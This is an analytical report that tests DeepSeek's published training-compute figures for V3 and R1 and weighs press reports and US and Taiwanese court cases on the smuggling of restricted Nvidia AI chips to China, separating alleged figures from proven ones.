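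Dividing 2.788 million GPU-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the lab's paper on its reasoning model, gives July 2024 as V3's knowledge cutoff, almost five months before the release, which leaves enough time for a run of that length. A run on 4,096 chips for 28 days would also fit, so the arithmetic doesn't confirm the number of chips. It doesn't confirm their type either, because H100s would give the same result, and the numerical traces that chips leave in a model's weights can't be used to distinguish H100s from the chips DeepSeek reported.

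### Why the run was cheap

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus another that all tokens share. A model of the same total size that used every parameter for every token would need about 18 times as many operations.

DeepSeek also did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic. 8-bit numbers take up half as much memory as 16-bit ones, and the chip can multiply them twice as fast. The real gain is smaller because some steps still need 16 bits. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two smaller models and found that it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

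The third saving is compressed attention. A model has to keep information about earlier tokens in memory while it generates new ones, and V3 stores this in a compressed form that takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3 405B. This mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it also helps with training a reasoning model, which generates a lot of text during training.

Llama took eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3, almost entirely because it used nearly ten times as many operations per token. V3's low GPU-hour total is therefore mainly a result of its design, which outsiders can inspect, and doesn't depend on DeepSeek having run its chips extraordinarily fast.

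### What DeepSeek reported for R1

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no computing figures. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left them out deliberately, because they would show that it had more GPUs than its account suggested. DeepSeek published the figures that September, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

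DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason purely by trial and error, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. These and the V3 figures are the only ones DeepSeek has disclosed for the computing used to train the two models.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
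| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The R1 stages add up to $294,000, about 5% of the total. A rough check suggests this is plausible, even though it looks very low for a model that shook the stock market. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, each using 512 answers. DeepSeek capped the answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that, so the model cannot have written more than about 211 billion tokens. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives 1,850 tokens per second per chip as the speed at which DeepSeek's H800s generate text for users. At that speed, writing 211 billion tokens would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, and training on them would take roughly 40,000 more. The sum,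 about 72,000 GPU-hours, is well below the reported 101,000. Very long answers are slower to generate than this assumes, but most of R1-Zero's answers were far below the cap.

Patel and colleagues also expected that generating R1's training examples had taken a lot of computing power. DeepSeek reported using 5,000 GPU-hours for about 800,000 examples. At the same speed, that is enough to generate about 40,000 tokens per example, so DeepSeek could have discarded many bad attempts. The disclosed figures don't support the suspicion that R1 needed a large hidden cluster, at least for the final version.

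DeepSeek also wrote in the supplement that it had used older chips, having "utilized the A100 GPUs to prepare for the experiments with a smaller model", one with 30 billion parameters. Reuters, in an article carried by CTV News, called this the first time the company had acknowledged owning A100s. Patel had already counted High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s among the numbers DeepSeek had made public, so the news was mostly that the lab had used them for R1. The $294,000 does not include the GPU-hours for this preparation.

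The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that Nvidia had confirmed that the H800s were delivered before the restrictions took effect. This supports the view that DeepSeek bought the 512 chips lawfully, but it doesn't cover DeepSeek's other chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that referees asked DeepSeek for clarifications, but peer review adds only limited support because referees do not normally audit a lab's computers.

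### The costs outside the final run

Even if the reported final run is plausible, we learn little from it about what DeepSeek spent on the work leading up to it. The lab has disclosed some of its experiments without giving their cost. To test 8-bit training, for example, it trained a model with about 230 billion parameters on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens. At the 155 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give for a model of that size, this took about 4% as many operations as the whole of V3. Comparing 8-bit with 16-bit training requires two such runs, which brings the test to about 8%. Patel and colleagues report that a team took several months to develop compressed attention.

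In the best published estimate, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that all the pretraining experiments together probably used two to four times the reported computing power. That would be 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU-hours, or $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's price. Lambert had no data from DeepSeek and was generalising from how labs usually work. They try many ideas on small models, and only the best get a large run. He says his own team trained about 1,000 models before settling on the post-training method for one release.

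Even at the top of this range, DeepSeek would not have needed hidden chips. According to Patel, DeepSeek bought its cluster in late 2023, and 2,048 chips can supply about 20 million GPU-hours in the 14 months before V3's release. The experiments in Lambert's estimate and the final run together need at most 14 million. DeepSeek also had to train other models on the cluster in that time, but it could run smaller experiments on the A100s.

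Lambert's other estimate is much larger: close to $500 million for a year of DeepSeek's operations, including staff and hundreds of millions of dollars for computing. This estimate depends on how many chips the lab has, and one of his two sources for that was Patel's figure of 50,000, so it is not independent support for a large fleet. Lambert also described those chips as "A100 equivalent", although Patel had written "Hopper". The Decoder found outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Much of that spread depends on whether people counted only computing time for V3 or added salaries and the full purchase price of the chips.

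DeepSeek also only partly disclosed the computing power it used to generate training data. The 5,000 GPU-hours of V3's post-training do not include the time an early R1 model spent writing some of V3's training examples. DeepSeek might also have saved money by using text from other companies' models. Its researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web and so included text written by other AI models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said in a *Nature* news article reprinted by Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek had not needed them.

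The training figures also leave out the chips that answer users' questions, and DeepSeek itself published the best numbers for those. In a description of its serving system published on 1 March 2025, the lab wrote that V3 and R1 had run on an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day in late February, with a peak of 2,224. The peak alone shows that DeepSeek had more H800s than the 2,048 that trained V3. It is far below the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate, but the lab did not disclose how many chips its researchers were using that day.

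### False or incomplete?

On 27 January 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that several experts thought DeepSeek's claims were "likely misleading or downright untrue". These are different accusations. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours would be untrue if the final run had really taken 10 million. It would be misleading if it were correct but covered less than readers assumed. Arithmetic and records can expose a false figure, but the only way to detect an incomplete one is to ask what it covers.

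Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong", but they argued that it was incomplete. They compared it to giving the price of one part as the price of the whole product. Lambert wrote that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a note that he mostly meant the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated what it left out. Critics also got the scope wrong. Allen told Congress that the V3 figure excluded post-training, although it includes 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage.

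Press reports on R1 repeated the confusion eight months later. Reuters set the $294,000 beside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3, so the combined $5.87 million is the closer comparison. Reuters also gave the total training time as 80 hours, leaving out the 198 hours for R1-Zero. Scientific American included the $6 million for V3, but under a subheading that put the model's cost at $300,000.

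The final training run for V3 probably did cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, but that was not the full cost of building the model, and DeepSeek never wrote that it was. The lab did encourage the misunderstanding, however. In their introduction, Zhao and colleagues contrast the "just 2,048" H800s used to train V3 with the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in the clusters of Google, Meta and xAI. They are comparing the chips for one training run with clusters built for many, and they don't mention DeepSeek's other chips. Later they write that their network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had held it to just over two thousand. This could mean that the lab had no more H800s, or that its other chips were in different buildings or lacked the right network equipment, as Lambert suggested.

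## Judging press reports from the black market, 2024 and 2025

Outsiders could test DeepSeek's training figures because the lab had published them with the model. Smugglers publish nothing comparable, and the largest prosecution came only in 2026, so most public knowledge of the trade in 2024 and 2025 came from reporters who sought out sellers. They found many, but it was much harder to establish how many chips those sellers had.

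### What each kind of evidence is worth

The table lists the main kinds of evidence in rough order of strength.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips a reporter saw or photographed | The chips were in that place on that day | The label may not match the chip, or the owner may have bought it before the rules applied. A photo from the seller may show someone else's stock. |
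| A contract | Two parties agreed on a model, a quantity and a price | The seller may never deliver. The same chips can appear in several contracts as traders resell them. |
| A public tender document | A named institution wanted the chips or, in an award notice, chose a supplier | A call for bids is only a plan. |
| A seller's account | How the trade works and what chips cost | Sellers exaggerate to win customers, or play down their business to avoid attention. |
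| An online listing | Someone expects to find buyers | Posting costs almost nothing, and several brokers may advertise the same goods. |

How the evidence ranks depends partly on the question. A single H100 in a Chinese laboratory is good evidence that smuggling happens, but almost no evidence of its scale. A contract for 2,000 chips is better evidence of scale, even if nobody has seen the chips.

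Double counting is easy in a market with many middlemen. Suppose an importer expects 300 chips and offers them to three brokers, who each advertise all 300. A reporter who adds up all four claims will get 1,200.

### Shops, listings and tenders

The first large count of sellers appeared in The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (July 2024). Reporters found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, and contacted 25 of them. Many of the sellers the reporters verified said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month. The 45 or so distributors they did not contact may have been little more than advertisements.

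The reporters also confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and looked at transaction records, photographs and customs filings. According to the filings, a merchant in Shenzhen received 20 Nvidia GPUs from Singapore and 40 from an exporter based in Taiwan in March 2024. The filings did not give the model, but the merchant told the newspaper that they were A100s, which were restricted. The number of chips is therefore documented, but the only evidence that they needed a licence is the merchant's word.

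A 26-year-old student said he had carried six chips from Singapore to China in his luggage, for a fee of $100 per chip. The newspaper did not name the model. Epoch AI lists the chips as A100s in one table and H100s in another, and an H100 has three times the computing power of an A100. This uncertainty hardly matters for six chips, but it would matter for a large shipment.

The Wall Street Journal warned that sellers might not have the chips they advertised, or might be offering refurbished older ones. It thought counterfeits of Nvidia's best chips would be nearly impossible to make. This makes reports of completed sales more credible, since a buyer would soon notice a slow chip, but it doesn't show that sellers had the chips they advertised. Most of the sellers took preorders and promised delivery within weeks, so much of the supply they described was probably not in China yet.

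The New York Times published a similar count in August. According to Epoch AI, the Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of the sellers. Many of these shops could be the same ones the Wall Street Journal found a month earlier, so the two counts can't be added.

Online listings gave much larger numbers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of single cards. The total came to around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the report called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Merchants had told the Wall Street Journal that they had at most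 dozens of chips in stock at a time. Much bigger sellers may have entered the market within months, but exaggerated or overlapping listings more likely explain most of the gap.

Tender documents are better evidence that restricted chips reached their users, because a university that publishes a purchase isn't trying to attract customers. The Wall Street Journal found official procurement documents for H100s and other restricted chips, with Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the main buyers. The New York Times worked with C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, and reported more than a dozen state-affiliated buyers. C4ADS gave the number as 12 in its own announcement. But the Wall Street Journal described the quantities as limited, and companies that buy privately have no reason to publish tenders.

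### Three large deals

Small shops could not have supplied a leading lab. The claim that smuggling had become a large business was based mostly on three deals reported in August 2024, each described by the broker who arranged it.

Swanson and Fu's New York Times article, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, described an electronics market in Shenzhen where one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A business owner said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photos and a message in which he and his supplier arranged an April delivery for $103 million. The message is stronger evidence than his word alone because it gives a price and a date, but it and the photos came from the seller. The newspaper interviewed more than 85 officials,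 executives and analysts and still described the scale of the trade as unclear.

A week later, *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu 2024), published by The Information, drew on interviews with eight smugglers and on procurement documents. The eight may not have run separate networks, because brokers in this market often buy from each other. One of them, who called himself William, said he had sold an appliance company in eastern China 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the servers in Malaysia. By William's account, they found everything in place, and the servers left for China shortly afterwards. Nvidia could have checked this story against its own inspection records, but it gave Liu only a general statement.

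The third deal has the strongest evidence. The Information visited the Hong Kong warehouse of a broker called Mike in May 2024 and reported 600 servers there, which would hold 4,800 H100s. A warehouse of servers is hard to fake for a visitor, but Liu does not describe anyone opening the servers to check. Only Mike's word supports the claim that he sold them to Chinese buyers for about $230 million.

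Liu also wrote that scores of small firms often made more than $100 million from a single order. The article describes one order of that size, William's, and one stock that Mike sold for more. These two examples deserve more weight than the generalisation.

The three deals had similar prices: no more than $51,500 per chip for the New York Times' seller, $50,000 for William and about $48,000 for Mike. The Wall Street Journal's sellers asked for less, at least about $300,000 for a server of eight, or $37,500 per chip, but the large deals were a few months older and the sellers said prices had more than halved in a year. The similar prices suggest that all three men knew the market, but they don't show that the deals took place, because a broker who invented an order would also quote the going rate.

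In December 2024 The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China. Nvidia had then asked Supermicro and Dell, which build servers around its chips, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. According to the Reuters summary in ThePrint's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*, five people involved in smuggling said they had got through Supermicro's inspections. A person close to Supermicro said some customers had copied serial numbers from servers they had bought onto other servers. The five smugglers may include some of the eight Liu interviewed in the summer, and the detail about serial numbers has a single source. If it is right, a successful inspection is weaker evidence than it seems, because the serial numbers an inspector checks may have been copied onto different servers.

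### A billion dollars in three months

By early 2025 traders had moved on to Blackwell chips. WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls, summarised a Wall Street Journal report of 2 March in which some sellers promised Blackwell systems within six weeks. In June the Journal described four Chinese engineers who had carried suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train a model on rented servers. According to the excerpt on OODA Loop, people in the industry told the Journal that smuggling had become harder in recent months.

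A month later, on 24 July, the Financial Times gave the opposite impression, reporting that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in April. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) lists the newspaper's sources as sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Both newspapers could be right, because tighter enforcement makes each shipment harder, while the loss of the H20 gave buyers a new reason to pay for smuggled chips.

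The $1 billion figure is an estimate. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) quotes the Financial Times as writing that the contracts it reviewed showed shipments "estimated to be more than" that amount. Other outlets left this detail out of their headlines. BNN Bloomberg's headline described the chips as entering China, while Engadget's was *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. A contract is better evidence that chips were sold than that they entered China, because a trader can sell chips that are still in Malaysia.

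One company also accounts for much of the total. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times attributed almost $400 million of sales to a reseller called Gate of the Era. If that company's sales figures were inflated, the true total would be much lower.

The number of chips is less certain than the amount of money. The $1 billion figure uses black-market prices, which Epoch AI thinks can be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. Epoch AI converts the total into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, by assuming that 55% were B200s. The Financial Times called the B200 the most sought-after and widely available chip on the market, but Epoch AI chose the percentage itself. If there were fewer B200s and more H100s, the same money would have bought less computing power.

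### Data centres in the desert

Bloomberg's report on western China, published on 9 July 2025, is the clearest example of a plan that later writers described as a purchase. Its reporters reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings, and found that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centres in the last quarter of 2024. These were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips. The companies wrote that they aimed to buy H100s and H200s, both of which are restricted. The reporters confirmed that one site in the Gobi Desert was under construction.

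None of the documents explained how the companies would get the chips. Bloomberg wrote that it had found no evidence that China had obtained them or would be able to. The Asia Business Daily's summary includes this finding directly below a headline that contradicts it, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. A building site confirms only that someone is spending money on construction. The developers may also have named the best chips in their applications because local officials were more likely to approve an ambitious project.

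Bloomberg asked more than ten people, including US investigators and people in the Chinese black market, about the plans. None knew of a network that could buy and manage more than 100,000 restricted chips. Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips, which one of them said was too few to worry about.

That estimate also deserves some doubt. The three deals of summer 2024 alone add up to about 9,200 chips. If they all took place and the officials were right, reporters at two publications happened to find more than a third of all the banned chips in China. The officials had also served in the government responsible for the controls, so they had a reason to play down the smuggling. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips in 2024, but its range started at 10,000.

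### On camera in Hong Kong and Shenzhen

Gamers Nexus, a video channel that covers PC hardware, released a long film about the trade in August 2025 and later published the text as *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). The team travelled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They met middlemen, users, repair shop owners and a Chinese buyer in the United States who stripped video cards and shipped the chips to Chinese companies. One of the channel's viewers met another smuggler, who tested GPUs in the back of a Prius.

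These interviews are strong evidence of how the trade works at street level, because viewers can see the people and their workshops, but they are weak evidence of its size. Each interviewee introduced the team to at least one other, so the team could follow the chain from smuggler to user but mostly met people who knew each other. Such interviews can't support a figure like the "billions of dollars a year" that Gamers Nexus gives for the market.

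The film also shows why seeing a chip does not prove how it arrived. The team found a pile of now-restricted GPUs, and a professor insisted that they were obtained legally, which is quite possible if they arrived before the rules changed. Repair shops salvaged parts from broken boards and rebuilt GPUs with more memory than Nvidia's own versions, so some of the products on sale in China were models Nvidia never offered.

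### Nvidia's denials

Through 2024 Nvidia mostly answered these reports with statements about its own conduct. It told the Wall Street Journal that it worked primarily with well-known partners and held all transactions to the same standard. It told the New York Times that it complied with the controls but "cannot track products after they are sold", and told The Information that grey-market resales were a burden on its business. Gregory Allen disagreed, telling Liu that a smuggled sale was better for Nvidia's finances than no sale, as long as Nvidia did not do the smuggling. The company's statements about its own compliance could all be true even if smugglers were moving thousands of chips a month.

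In 2025 Nvidia began to dispute the smuggling itself. When its customer Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the stories as "tall tales", according to PC Gamer. On 17 May Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the hardware was too big to smuggle easily, since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, Fortune reported.

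The weight argument counts against smuggling by suitcase, but not by truck or cargo plane. The sellers whom reporters met also dealt mostly in single cards and eight-GPU servers, rather than Nvidia's largest systems, which hold 72 GPUs. By May 2025 there was evidence of smuggling, some of it weak, from customs filings, tender documents and a warehouse visit, and Nvidia had reportedly been making inquiries at the government's request for months. A company that cannot track its products after a sale would not expect to have much evidence of its own.

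US officials soon contradicted Huang. A few weeks later, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, said that chip smuggling was clearly happening, though he didn't name Nvidia. When lawmakers asked David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, whether smuggling was taking place, he answered, "Simply put, yes," according to the Lokmat Times. Neither official gave a number, so their statements contradict Huang's claim of "no evidence" but don't support any particular estimate.

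Nvidia then shifted to an economic argument, telling both Bloomberg and the Financial Times in July that building data centres from smuggled products made no business or technical sense, partly because it would not service them. Lack of support is a real drawback, but some of the sellers in the Wall Street Journal's reporting offered three-year guarantees that did not involve Nvidia, and Gamers Nexus filmed independent repair shops at work. Buyers were also paying well above the normal price, so they evidently thought the chips were worth buying despite the drawbacks.

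Huang gave up the denial in December 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reports that after a session with two House committees on 1 December, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". The session was closed, so the wording is Meeks's. Huang's written statement for the Senate two days later is more guarded but also implies that smuggling happens: "no company alone can stop smuggling" (quoted in Hanson, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, 2026).

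### Which reports held up

Later US criminal cases support the central claim of the 2024 reports, that an organised trade was moving restricted chips to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors in Florida told a court that a fake property company had helped to ship 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s (summarised by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). The Wall Street Journal's impression that the market was relatively small now looks like an underestimate, or at least soon became outdated.

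Later evidence also supports the reports of sales to universities. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to identify direct purchases of restricted chips by universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026.

Part of the Financial Times' account has support too. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers, including some with B200s, reached China in April and May 2025, which matches the newspaper's account in both period and chip model. But Epoch AI points out that nobody can tell how many of the newspaper's chips came from those shipments. The Financial Times article mentions Supermicro servers throughout, but also Dell and Asus products, and smaller smugglers could have brought in Supermicro servers by other routes. Adding the two amounts would risk counting the same servers twice, and the prosecutors' allegation does not confirm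 the newspaper's full $1 billion.

The three large deals of 2024 are still unconfirmed. In April 2026 Epoch AI listed all of them with the figures the brokers had given reporters. Later cases make such deals more believable because they involve similar methods and larger sums, but they don't show that the servers in these three deals reached China.

There is also no public evidence that the desert data centres received their 115,000 chips. Finding H200s there would no longer prove smuggling, because Chinese companies have been able to buy that model under a US licence since January 2026. An investigator would have to find H100s, or show that the H200s had arrived before then.

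## Using court cases: what prosecutors alleged and what was proved

Criminal cases have produced the most detailed evidence about chip smuggling. Prosecutors can force banks, server makers and shippers to hand over records, and can offer a smuggler a lighter sentence in return for testimony, while reporters had to rely on what brokers chose to show them. But much of what people quote from these cases is still only alleged, and even a guilty plea often proves less than the headlines suggest.

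### From investigation to conviction

An investigation shows only that officials thought something was worth looking into. Many end without charges.

US federal charges usually start with a complaint, which an agent swears to before a judge, or an indictment, which a grand jury approves. Both require probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. A grand jury hears the prosecutors' evidence without the defence present, so an indictment is best read as a detailed account of what prosecutors think they can prove. In the Supermicro case, a footnote to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, states that "every fact described should be treated as an allegation".

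A guilty plea is much stronger evidence than an allegation, because the defendant admits the crime in court and the judge has to find a factual basis for it. However, the defendant admits only the offences in the plea, often after bargaining over them, and the plea doesn't establish anyone else's guilt.

To convict, a jury must unanimously find that prosecutors proved every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but it does not have to accept every number in the indictment. Many of the chip cases are about conspiracy, which is an agreement to break the law, so a jury could convict without deciding how many chips reached China, or whether any did.

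Prosecutors can prove a conspiracy to smuggle chips even if no chips reached China. In a case from the spring of 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that three people named Zheng, Kelly and English began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers from a Californian company in the names of Thai firms and send them on to China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the three had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". If that is right, convicting all three would be no reason to raise an estimate of how many chips are in China.

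### The main cases

The table gives the latest step in each case that a court record or news report confirms. The chip counts for Singapore, ALX Solutions and Hao Global come from Epoch AI. The Florida and Earthmade figures come from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), and the Taiwanese figures come from *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026).

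| Case | Date | Chips | Value | Evidence that they reached China | Latest confirmed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Charged February 2025 | About 15,600 H100s, if all the money bought H100s | $390 million | Weak: the charges are about lying to suppliers | Three men charged |
| ALX Solutions, California | Charged August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | No total given | Prosecutors' allegation | Two people charged |
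| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper), Texas | Pleas in October 2025 | 1,776 H100s believed to have arrived | $160 million, including failed attempts | Plea deal | Owner and company pleaded guilty, two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Charged November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | $3.9 million in payments | Prosecutors' allegation | Four people charged |
| Supermicro, New York | Charged March 2026 | Perhaps 16,000 to 80,000 | $2.5 billion bought, $510 million traced to China | Indictment | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one man at large |
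| Keelung, Taiwan | Charged August 2026 | 74 of 130 B300 servers | No total given | Prosecutors' allegation | Nine people charged |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Charged October 2026 | No count given | $300 million | Prosecutors' allegation | Company head arrested |

Some of these cases may have gone further. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US cases and mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one decision to exclude key evidence, but doesn't give every defendant's outcome.

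Prosecutors in Singapore charged the three men with fraud, not smuggling. They accused them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment, and could win without showing that any of it reached China. The number of chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists $140 million of servers under one defendant, Li Ming, and $250 million under a company, Aperia, and counts them as 5,600 and 10,000 H100s. Both work out at exactly $25,000 per chip, so Epoch AI seems to have divided the dollar amounts by a typical chip price. If the servers held other chips, or if much of the money paid for other parts, the counts are wrong.

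The chips believed to have arrived in the Hao Global case were worth about a quarter of the reported $160 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Alan Hao Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, reported that his company had sold chips worth $160 million to Chinese businesses. Particle.news' *DOJ Secures AI-Chip Smuggling Plea*, a summary of press coverage, puts the number of chips exported or targeted for export at more than 7,000. That is about $23,000 per chip, which is a normal price. At that price, the 1,776 chips believed to have arrived were worth about $40 million.

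The payments in the case also suggest a smaller trade. Dallas Express reported that Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, which is closer to $40 million than to $160 million, though Chinese buyers may have owed more. It also reported that the authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash.

Two other men charged in Operation Gatekeeper, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty and were due to face a jury in Houston, according to The Wire China. Arnold & Porter describes Yuan as the head of a Virginia IT company and Gong as the owner of a New York technology company. Hsu's plea does not show whether they are guilty.

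The Florida case is small by comparison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Hon Ning Ho of Tampa among the four people arrested. Prosecutors say the company used as the buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. Agents stopped the 50 H200s, which would have added about 40% to the computing power of the 400 A100s.

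Prosecutors in the Earthmade case allege that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Dennis names the company's head as Greg Lui and puts the wire payments at $176 million of the alleged $300 million. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the servers left Los Angeles. Prosecutors will therefore have to show that Lui knew where the servers were really going.

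Adding up dollar figures from different cases is risky because they can measure different things. Dennis arrives at roughly $974 million of "diverted chips and servers" by adding the Supermicro, Earthmade, Hao Global and Florida figures. The Supermicro figure is the value of servers that prosecutors trace to China, the Earthmade figure is the value of a whole alleged scheme, the Hao Global figure includes chips that never arrived, and the Florida figure is money received. Dennis acknowledges under a chart that each figure measures something slightly different, but a reader who sees only the total would not know this.

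Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia servers. If each of the 74 servers that allegedly entered China held eight B300s, they contained about 590 chips, or 1,500 H100-equivalents. One version of the story calls the nine "Nvidia employees". EconoTimes gives the date, the prosecutors' office and the number of servers but no employers, so this detail should be treated as unconfirmed. It could easily be a mistake made in shortening the story.

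### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns three people linked to Supermicro, the Californian server maker. A grand jury indictment made public on 19 March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant.

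According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. Prosecutors say the two men told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the case, to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro allegedly often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. Prosecutors say a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while false documents listed Company-1 as the final user.

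As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, describes how the defendants allegedly got past these checks. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

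The conspirators also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones. An audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. That December, before a Commerce Department inspection, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors say Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

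These allegations make The Information's single-source report of copied serial numbers more believable, though the people involved were not necessarily the same.

### Two figures, $2.5 billion and $510 million

Prosecutors say that Company-1, an intermediary, bought a total of about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. The only amount they explicitly trace to China is at least $510 million of servers, which they say went there over about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

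The real total could be much higher than $510 million. Prosecutors also allege in the indictment that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that "most of the servers it ordered" went to China. Most of the $2.5 billion in orders would be at least $1.25 billion, but prosecutors give no dates or quantities for servers beyond the $510 million. Based on this passage, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were diverted.

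The estimate of computing power depends heavily on which dollar figure is used. Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, assuming half were B200s. With the same mix and prices, $1.25 billion would be about 40,000 chips, or 70,000 H100-equivalents, and $510 million would be about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents.

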